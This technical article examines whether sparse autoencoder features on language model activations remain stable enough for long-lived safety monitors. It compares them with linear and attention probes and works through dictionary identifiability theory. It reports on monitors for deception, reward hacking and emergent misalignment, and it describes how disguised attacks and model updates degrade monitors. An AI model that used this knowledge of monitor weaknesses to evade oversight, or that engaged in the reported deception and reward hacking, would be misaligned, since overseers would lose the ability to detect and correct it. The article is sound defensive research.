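# Are sparse dictionary features stable enough for long-lived safety monitors?

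## What is a monitor built on dictionary features?

A dictionary-based safety monitor reads a language model's internal activity while the model runs and raises an alarm when certain patterns, called features, appear. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to split this activity into thousands or millions of parts, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "feature-wise monitoring" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, and list it among several ways to watch a model's internals as well as its text. Such monitors are appealing because they might detect deceptive reasoning that leaves no trace in the output.

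When developers retrain the dictionary or update the model, the features a monitor relies on may no longer mean what they did when they were chosen.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Monitors often take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines, each of these activations has 1,152 numbers.

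Most entries, or neurons, do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An alarm on that neuron would be useless for detecting any one of the four.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. The directions can overlap a little without much confusion because only a few concepts are present at any moment. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every concept. The hypothesis still motivates the method,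 because if concepts are directions and few are present at once, one can try to recover the list of directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into feature values, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from those values. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries, and let $M$ be the width of the dictionary, meaning its number of features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder computes

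$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ acts as a detector for feature $i$. The encoder multiplies the activation by that row and adds an offset, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak results to zero. The column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's direction, the vector that the decoder adds back in proportion to the feature's value. The dictionary is the full set of these directions. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the loss

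$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the first term measures the rebuilding error and $S$ penalises the use of many features. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade between the two. No human labels enter at this stage.

The common varieties of SAE differ in how they keep most feature values at zero:

- L1 SAEs set negative values to zero and use the sum of the feature values as the penalty $S$, which also pushes down the values of features that really are present.
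- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values on each token, set the rest to zero and need no penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, set anything below it to zero, and penalise the number of active features instead of their size.

These choices matter for a monitor because a feature's value in a TopK dictionary depends on the whole dictionary. The feature can drop to zero on a token merely because $k$ others were stronger. With a fixed threshold, each feature's value depends only on its own detector. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a detector's raw output is often low but still positive when its concept is absent. A threshold of zero lets these outputs through, and a higher one removes them.

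In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained L1 dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which in the largest dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000. One feature, number 31,164,353, fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other bridges and monuments. The team showed that when this feature fired strongly, a reference to the bridge was almost always present, but they had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept appears. A monitor's miss rate depends on that reliability, so a convincing label on a feature is no evidence that the feature catches every case.

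### Building a monitor, step by step

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe how to build a monitor on dictionary features in enough detail to follow. They worked at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o, and two of their tasks were detecting harassment and violence in text.

They first trained the dictionary, a TopK SAE with roughly half a million features and $k = 64$, on 136 billion tokens' worth of activations from the base model. They then continued training on activations from the chat model over 7.7 billion tokens of chat-formatted conversation. None of this training was specific to harassment or violence. Before using the dictionary for detection, they replaced the TopK rule with a single JumpReLU threshold for all features, which allowed each feature to be computed independently. They set the threshold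 so that an average of 64 features were active per token.

Tillman and Mossing next chose the features, using 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for the categories of restricted content. For each passage, they took the maximum value that each feature reached on any token (max-pooling), so that one violent phrase in a long conversation would still count. They averaged these maxima separately over the positive and negative training passages, then ranked the features by the absolute difference between the two averages. Using the top 1,000 or so features worked well across tasks.

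They combined the chosen features with a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature's value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, used a simpler method, training decision trees to recognise prompts about biological weapons. One simplified tree used three features, which fired on dangerous pathogens, on turning something into an aerosol, and on keeping a pathogen viable. Such a tree is easy to read, but the trees performed worse than logistic regression.

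Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a score into an alarm. The standard way is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that trigger an alarm, and set the threshold at the score that only this share of harmless inputs exceeds. Recall is then the share of harmful inputs that the monitor catches. Tillman and Mossing's test set for harassment held 373 negative passages, so a 1% false-positive rate permits three false alarms. The threshold then depends on a handful of unusual passages, and the operator of a service that handles millions of requests would want far more harmless data before trusting it.

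The last step is to validate the monitor on examples that were not used to train it or to choose its threshold. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that the monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on how the monitor ranks examples, not on the threshold. Validation should also include data from sources other than those used for training. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues noticed that one of their classifiers treated a feature for academic formatting requests ("use 2000 words and italics for headers") as strong evidence of harmlessness. Such requests were correlated with harmlessness in their synthetic training data, but they are irrelevant to whether a prompt is dangerous.

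### What is frozen, and how a probe differs

Once the monitor goes into service, its builders normally leave it alone. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes this as common practice for activation monitors in general: teams train them once and keep them fixed while the model underneath receives updates. A frozen dictionary monitor consists of

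- the layer it reads, the text format it expects and the rule for pooling over tokens;
- the encoder's weights, offsets and feature thresholds;
- the list of chosen features, stored as positions in the dictionary;
- the weights that combine them;
- the alarm threshold.

The decoder is not on this list because the monitor never reconstructs the model's activations. The written descriptions people attached to the features belong on it informally, since operators will rely on them to understand an alarm. The language model is not on the list either, and its developers can change it without touching any of the listed parts.

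The simpler alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier trained directly on labelled activations. It computes $w \cdot x + b$ for a single learned direction $w$ and turns the result into a score. It needs no dictionary and little labelled data. The probes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) used at most 1,000 labelled examples per task, split between training and testing. But a probe is harder to interpret than a dictionary feature, because training it doesn't reveal what $w$ responds to. The formatting feature above was found because individual features have recognisable triggers.

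On any one token, a monitor that takes a weighted sum of dictionary features behaves like a linear probe whose direction depends on which features are active. This is because the sum is a linear function of the activation as long as the same features stay active. Evidence about frozen probes is therefore relevant to dictionary monitors, but it isn't conclusive. Unlike in a probe, a small shift in the activation can push a feature across its threshold and switch part of the sum on or off.

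Logistic regression and SAEs differ more sharply when they are retrained. Logistic regression with the usual squared penalty on its weights has a single best solution for given data, so the random start makes no real difference to where training ends. The SAE loss has many local optima, so two training runs can both produce good dictionaries that contain different features.

### Three changes

Three events can disturb a dictionary monitor, and studies do not always keep them apart.

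Using a new seed means training the dictionary again on the same model and data, but from different random starting weights. Even in the best case, the features come back in a different order. Position 31,164,353 would hold a feature unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge, and a monitor that stored its features by position would read the wrong ones. For this reason, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count two dictionaries as equivalent if their directions agree after reordering and rescaling. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match features by the similarity of their directions before counting how many returned. If a feature has no counterpart, someone has to identify and label whatever replaced it.

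A new width means a dictionary with more or fewer features. Templeton and colleagues' 1-million-feature dictionary had a feature for popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, while their 34-million-feature dictionary had one for the bridge specifically. With a larger dictionary, a monitor may therefore need several narrow features in place of one broad one. Changing the width also changes the random start, because a dictionary of a different size needs new starting weights.

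With a new model version, the developers alter the language model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data) or by storing its weights at lower precision. Duan states the resulting question formally, for probes. Let $\phi^{M}(x)$ be the activation that model $M$ produces on input $x$, and let $h$ be a monitor trained on those activations. After an update turns $M$ into $M'$, the frozen monitor computes $h(\phi^{M'}(x))$, and the damage is the difference in AUC on the same test inputs,

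$$\Delta AUC = AUC(h \circ \phi^{M'}) - AUC(h \circ \phi^{M}).$$

We call a monitor stale if it has lost accuracy in this way. The same definition applies to a dictionary monitor, where $h$ includes the encoder.

When a team updates the model and retrains the dictionary together, it is hard to tell which change moved a feature. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous research release, addresses this problem for the common practice of fitting a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) at each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, starting each from the previous one. Some of the features that move between checkpoints would have moved from retraining alone. As a control, the paper proposes retraining the original dictionary with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged model. Only movement beyond what this control shows can count as evidence about the model.

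### Direction, firing and accuracy

"Stable" can refer to a feature's direction, the inputs on which it fires, or the monitor's accuracy, and in practice one of these can be stable while another is not.

A frozen dictionary's directions are stored numbers, so they stay fixed when the model changes, but when and how strongly its features fire can still change. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system and defines a feature's mean drift as the average size of the change in its value between the original model and the current one, over a set of inputs. The change can be systematic. Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, applied dictionaries from base models to the chat models made from them and found features that had come to fire on harmful instructions. Comparing directions would not have detected this, because the dictionary was the same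 for both models.

A monitor can also stay accurate when it loses individual features. One that sums 1,000 features may lose little accuracy if some disappear while others carry the same information, but one that depends on a single feature has no such redundancy. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this redundancy at least sometimes, because features that don't reappear individually can still reflect a small region of activation space that does.

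A monitor's "accuracy" can mean either its AUC or its error rate at a fixed threshold. Suppose an update raises the monitor's score by the same amount on every input. The ranking of inputs doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, but more of the harmless inputs now exceed the frozen threshold and the false-positive rate rises. Fixing this requires only a new threshold, which takes far less work than a new dictionary.

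The random seed sets a dictionary's starting weights for training and has no effect afterwards. A frozen dictionary on an unchanged model always computes the same feature values for the same activation. The monitor's accuracy can still fall if users start writing different things, but that would hurt a probe as well. The seed becomes a problem only when a team retrains the dictionary, because the model was updated or they want a larger dictionary, and expects to get the same features back.

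## Who uses such monitors, and do they beat plain probes?

Companies have described only a few uses of dictionary features for monitoring, and most are audits, which a team runs on a model during training or before release. A dictionary used in an audit only has to work on one model, or on the two versions being compared, and the team can train a new dictionary for the next release. But a monitor on live traffic has to keep working for as long as the service runs.

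### A detector on live traffic

The clearest example of a dictionary monitor in live use detects personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the monitor, which the interpretability company built with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. It finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can filter out this data before further processing.

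The detector reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that runs alongside the one answering the user. A dictionary of 32,768 features converts each token's layer 12 activation into feature values. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then assigns the token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none.

This arrangement avoids most of the trouble with model updates. Rakuten can replace the agent's model without changing the small one, so the dictionary is still used on the model it came from. But the small model receives only the agent's text, not its internal computation, so a monitor of this design could not detect deceptive reasoning that leaves no trace in the output.

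### Features in audits

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a dictionary to study models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after narrow training, such as GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code or on wrong advice about car maintenance. To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on its middle layer, using pre-training text. They then gave the model 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average value had risen.

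From the top 1,000 features, they kept the ten that most influenced the model's behaviour under steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. The most influential feature fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation separated misaligned models from aligned ones without error across the kinds of training data they examined.

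This alarm is about a whole model rather than a single message, and it can come early. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the team's standard test still scored the model as 0% misaligned. Bad answers appeared in that test only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues propose an early-warning system based on this result. They add that their case was fairly easy, partly because the fine-tuning was brief and left the model's activations similar enough for the existing dictionary to remain useful.

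Anthropic uses such methods in its system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the first to include evidence from tools that examine a model's internal mechanisms. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists dictionary features among the tools it tried when assessing the model's alignment.

The use was more systematic for Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026). According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and scanned them using features for reward hacking (gaming the training objective), deception, distress and the model's awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of that summary, places the dictionary about two-thirds of the way up the layers of a single snapshot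 of the model. Its features include "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The monitoring was repeated, but it covered a training run, so the dictionary did not need to remain usable after that run ended.

The classifiers for harassment, violence and biological weapons from the previous section were research experiments, so they provide evidence about accuracy but not about deployment.

### What Google deployed for Gemini

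Google DeepMind used probes on raw activations for its live monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the deployment of such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The team developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the designs in the paper's main comparison uses a dictionary.

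These probes are more elaborate than a single direction $w$. In the design the team selected for further tests, a small neural network first transforms each token's activation. Ten "attention heads" then assign learned weights to the tokens, and the probe takes weighted averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The window is needed for long prompts, because a plain average over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request until it is undetectable. The ordinary long prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

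The table gives some of their results. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
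| Standard attention probe | 3.53% | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

The selected probe performs nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash only the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories remained a serious weakness. The simplest probe is nearly useless on long prompts, so beating it does not show that a dictionary monitor is better than what Google would deploy.

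Retraining changes these probes too, because a probe that contains a neural network, unlike logistic regression, depends on its random start. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed, while the choice of design made a difference of 3.9 points. Probe builders can accept that variation because they need the new probe only to be accurate, and nobody has attached meanings to its parts.

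### Accuracy on an unchanged model

Tillman and Mossing found that, with enough training data, their monitor on GPT-4o's dictionary features beat a probe on raw activations for most of their tasks. But the monitor used each feature's maximum over the whole passage, while the probe used only the last token's activations. Max-pooling the raw activations did not help, probably because a single neuron's maximum mixes unrelated concepts. A fairer comparison would use a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to use.

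In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on dictionary features with five standard methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with ready-made JumpReLU dictionaries. The dictionary classifiers used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

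For each dataset, the team picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, as a practitioner would, and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with dictionary classifiers among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they picked a dictionary classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them did not meaningfully improve results when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. A dictionary classifier also did not beat logistic regression when the team deliberately corrupted the training labels.

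Pooling over tokens at first seemed to help dictionary classifiers. When both methods used only the last token, dictionary classifiers beat the raw methods on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, max-pooled dictionary classifiers beat last-token raw methods 19.6% of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues then added a raw attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and the figure fell to 8.7%. Earlier work on biological weapons found a slight advantage for dictionary features, but on a single dataset and against max-pooled raw activations, which Kantamneni and colleagues showed to be a weak baseline. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a better baseline.

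In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most relevant comparison for safety, on detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) that the training data lacked. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous prompt.

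A plain linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on this unfamiliar data. The best single dictionary feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the features to do better than the probe on unfamiliar data, since a classifier with a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The results contributed to their decision to lower the priority of basic SAE research.

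This is partly because the dictionary loses information. Smith and colleagues compared a probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations with one trained on the originals. The probe on reconstructions lost about 0.002 of AUC on familiar test data, but 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 after chat training. A dictionary can therefore look adequate in ordinary validation and still lack information a monitor needs when attackers change their wording.

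Features can also be narrower than they look. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. Tillman and Mossing likewise found that their dictionary monitor transferred worse than the raw probe in two of four tests where the language or format differed from the training data.

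Later results point the same way:

- Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data with known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them while still explaining about 71% of the variation in the data.
- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses artificial data, and scores classifiers by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The best SAE reached about 0.88, against 0.974 for plain probes. The probes had the advantage of labels for every feature, which an SAE never sees.
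- *ObserverBench* (2026) compares the two on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, in a task where the monitor guides an audit for attacks. On inputs no longer than those used to train the SAE, the dictionary classifier had an AUC of 0.956 and the plain probe 0.983. Over the full test, an average of 2.62 more attacks escaped with the dictionary.

Rakuten's detector is the main exception. Goodfire trained all its classifiers on synthetic messages, because it could not use customers' real personal data, and then tested them on real traffic. In that test, the dictionary classifier had higher recall than every probe on raw activations, including attention probes that the company had tuned extensively. It was also more robust than the raw probes to errors in the training labels.

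Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from most earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been unusually large, the task was to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. On English alone, the dictionary had no advantage on data like the training set. A small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the dictionary classifier at finding the exact extent of each item and beat it at finding at least half of it. Goodfire is also reporting on its own product. The notes to a podcast with two Goodfire staff, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, list personal data among the tasks on which dictionary features sometimes do worse than raw activations. A team with similarly unrepresentative training data has good reason to try both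 dictionary features and raw activations, but Rakuten's case does not outweigh the results on more than a hundred other datasets.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to DeepMind's conclusion about dictionaries in general. He argued that even a perfect dictionary, one that split activations into understandable features with nothing missing, might not yield classifiers that generalise much better than plain probes. If so, losing to a probe doesn't show that a dictionary represents concepts badly. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a scientific tool, but it doesn't help someone choosing a monitor, because it implies that better dictionaries might still lose to probes.

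### Reasons to use features anyway

Dictionary features could still be worth using if they needed fewer labelled examples, made alarms easier to understand, or revealed problems nobody had thought to look for.

The evidence that dictionary features reduce the number of labels needed is weak. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no average benefit from dictionary features at any size. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, the best method with little data was a probe on raw activations, using a prompt that asked the model whether the passage contained, for example, violence. This method takes extra computation for each check but needs no dictionary.

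There are other ways to improve a probe when positive examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained classifiers on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or many more. In a spam task, using 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 for the five best designs. In an honesty test with 340 negatives, the gain was 0.055. These averages pool different designs, so they don't show whether dictionary features outperform raw activations, but any kind of probe can use the extra negatives. Adding spam examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, although too many generated examples made the results worse.

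An operator with no labeled data can't train a supervised probe, but can search a dictionary's feature descriptions for "deception" and start monitoring the matching features. These descriptions may be wrong, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an operator who relied on the description would misread its alarms.

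Readable features have proved more useful for checking data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks. It worked because only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training any probes, so the near-perfect probe that outperformed the dictionary was trained on data the dictionary had helped correct. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

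Plain probes can reveal similar flaws with more work. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also scored highest on punctuation. Features are also not always easy to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a newer method, says that tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

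Readability also makes a dictionary monitor harder to replace than a probe. Even if the new features are just as accurate, they need new labels before operators can understand the monitor's alarms.

Discovery is the best-supported reason to train a dictionary, because building a probe requires knowing what to look for and collecting examples of it. Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to draw out misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm still appeared among the top 100 out of 2.1 million. The toxic persona feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. In the exchange that followed DeepMind's negative results, the researcher defending those results to Marks agreed that finding "unknown unknowns" remained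 promising.

Wang and colleagues already knew that their models misbehaved, and they used that knowledge to confirm which features mattered. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to read through the 100 features and recognise "sarcastic advice" as a warning sign. The auditor could then collect examples of the behaviour and train a plain probe to detect it from then on.

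## When does theory guarantee the same dictionary twice?

Whether retraining returns the same features depends first on whether only one dictionary fits the data. Mathematicians studied this question long before anyone trained a dictionary on a language model. In their version of the problem, called sparse coding, each data point is a mixture of a few unknown directions, and the task is to find those directions from the data alone. Under certain conditions, only one dictionary fits, so every training run that fits the data perfectly must find it.

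### The same up to order and scale

Suppose that every activation is exactly

$$x = Df,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the $M$ feature directions and $f$ lists the feature values, at most $k$ of them nonzero. Such a list is a $k$-sparse code. The data can never settle the order of the columns, because swapping two columns along with their values leaves every $x$ unchanged. Nor can they settle the scale, because one can double a direction and halve its values. The dictionary is identifiable if nothing else remains open. That is, any other dictionary $D'$ of the same width that rebuilds the data from $k$-sparse codes must satisfy

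$$D' = D P \Lambda,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $\Lambda$ multiplies each one by a nonzero number.

A monitor can still work after its features are reordered and rescaled if its owner has a table of old and new positions and a correction factor for each weight. Many training recipes also fix the length of every direction at 1, so rescaling can only flip a direction's sign. If feature values cannot be negative, the sign is fixed too.

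This definition assumes that a true dictionary $D$ exists. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) does not assume one. It defines identifiability as agreement between SAEs, so that two trained independently on unlimited data from the same source should have nearly the same directions and nearly the same feature values. A monitor's owner needs this kind of agreement, although two dictionaries could agree closely and both describe the model badly. Both definitions concern retraining on the same activations. An updated model produces different activations, so neither kind of guarantee applies to it.

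### Spark: when one activation has one code

An easier problem is to find only the code when the dictionary is already known. Whether that code is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them equals zero with at least one nonzero weight.

If the spark is greater than $2k$, every activation has at most one $k$-sparse code. Suppose two different $k$-sparse codes $f$ and $f'$ gave the same activation. Then $D(f - f') = 0$. Since $f - f'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, some set of at most $2k$ columns would be linearly dependent, contradicting the assumption about the spark. The converse also holds. If some set of $2k$ or fewer columns is linearly dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side gives two different $k$-sparse codes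 for the same activation.

In $n$ dimensions any $n+1$ columns are dependent, so the spark cannot exceed $n+1$. For activations of 768 numbers, the condition can therefore hold for $k$ up to 384. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix reaches this limit, so a dictionary of random directions would easily meet the condition at $k = 64$. But a trained dictionary is not random, and computing the spark of a particular matrix is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known. A dictionary can also meet the condition when 128 of its columns are nearly dependent, and then a tiny error in the activation could change the code completely.

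### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, solved the harder problem, in which both the dictionary and the codes are unknown. They proved that there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{M}{k}^2$$

For some sets of $k$-sparse codes, the data generated by any dictionary with spark above $2k$ determine both the dictionary and the codes, up to order and scale. Any competing dictionary of the same width that rebuilds the data exactly from $k$-sparse codes must therefore match the original up to order and scale, and it need not be assumed to satisfy the spark condition.

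The number comes from a counting argument. There are $\binom{M}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ active features, and the construction provides $k\binom{M}{k}$ data points for each. A competing dictionary also has only $\binom{M}{k}$ sets, so at least $k$ of the points from any one original set must share a set in the competitor. Hillar and Sommer choose the values so that any $k$ of these points are linearly independent. The shared points therefore span a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the competitor's $k$ directions must span the same one. Intersecting these subspaces then identifies the individual directions. For $k = 3$, the subspace of features 1, 2 and 3 meets the subspace of features 1, 4 and 5 only along the direction of feature 1.

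With 16 features and $k = 3$, there are 560 possible sets, and by the formula $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ data points are enough. Far fewer are usually enough. If the feature values are random, $k+1$ points per set suffice with probability one, or 2,240 in total. If the sets are also drawn at random, Hillar and Sommer guarantee uniqueness with 95% probability from 44,800 points.

None of these counts is attainable for a real dictionary. With 16,384 features and $k = 64$, there are about $10^{180}$ possible sets, so no training data could include even one example of each. Tillman and Mossing's dictionary had even more features and was trained on about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ tokens in its main run.

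Garfinkle and Hillar relaxed the theorem to allow for noise. If the competing dictionary rebuilds the data with a small enough error, its directions are off by at most a constant times that error. Their version also needs fewer points, $M(k-1)\binom{M}{k} + M$, or 17,936 in the example with 16 features.

Their theorem also covers a dictionary that is too wide, which matters because nobody knows how many features a language model really has. Let $\overline{M}$ be the width chosen and $M$ the true number of features, and suppose that each feature belongs to $r$ of the sets that occur in the data. Then at least

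$$M - (r-1)(\overline{M} - M)$$

of the true features appear in the learned dictionary. Imagine 16 features arranged in a circle, with each run of three neighbours forming an active set, so that $r = 3$. One surplus column still guarantees 14 of the 16 features, four guarantee 8, and eight guarantee none. For $k$ of 2 or more, $r$ has to be at least 2, so the guarantee is always gone by the time the dictionary is twice the true width.

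The spark condition only needs to hold for combinations of features that occur. In one of Garfinkle and Hillar's examples, five of six features are perpendicular and the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. These four are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and the condition fails for $k = 2$. But if the six features are arranged in a circle and only neighbours are ever active together, no two active pairs cover all four dependent features, and the data still determine the dictionary. This is encouraging for language models, where most combinations of features presumably never occur.

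### Coherence: a condition one can check

Because spark is so hard to compute, people often use coherence instead. The coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. It puts a floor under the spark. Suppose $s$ unit-length columns are dependent, with $\sum_i c_i d_i = 0$, and number them so that $c_1$ is the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $d_1$ gives

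$$|c_1| = \Big|\sum_{i \ge 2} c_i\, d_1 \cdot d_i\Big| \le (s-1)\,\mu\,|c_1|,$$

so $s$ is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. The spark therefore exceeds $2k$ whenever

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, $\mu(k-1) < 1$. This condition cannot guarantee unique codes, because for $k = 1$ it holds even if two columns are identical.

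A wide dictionary cannot have low coherence, because there is not enough room for so many directions to stay nearly perpendicular. The Welch bound makes this precise:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n(M-1)}}.$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.035, so the guarantee holds only up to $k = 14$, even for the best possible arrangement of directions. SAEs of this width often use a larger $k$. Gerasimov and colleagues used $k = 64$ in their main experiments, and the smallest value Song and colleagues tried at this width and dimension was 20.

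Trained dictionaries are also far from the best arrangement. A single pair of related features with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to $k = 1$, however well separated the others are.

A dictionary that fails this test can still be identifiable, because the coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition is very conservative because it depends only on the most strongly correlated pair of features. For example, a random dictionary in 768 dimensions fails it at $k = 64$ but still has a spark of 769.

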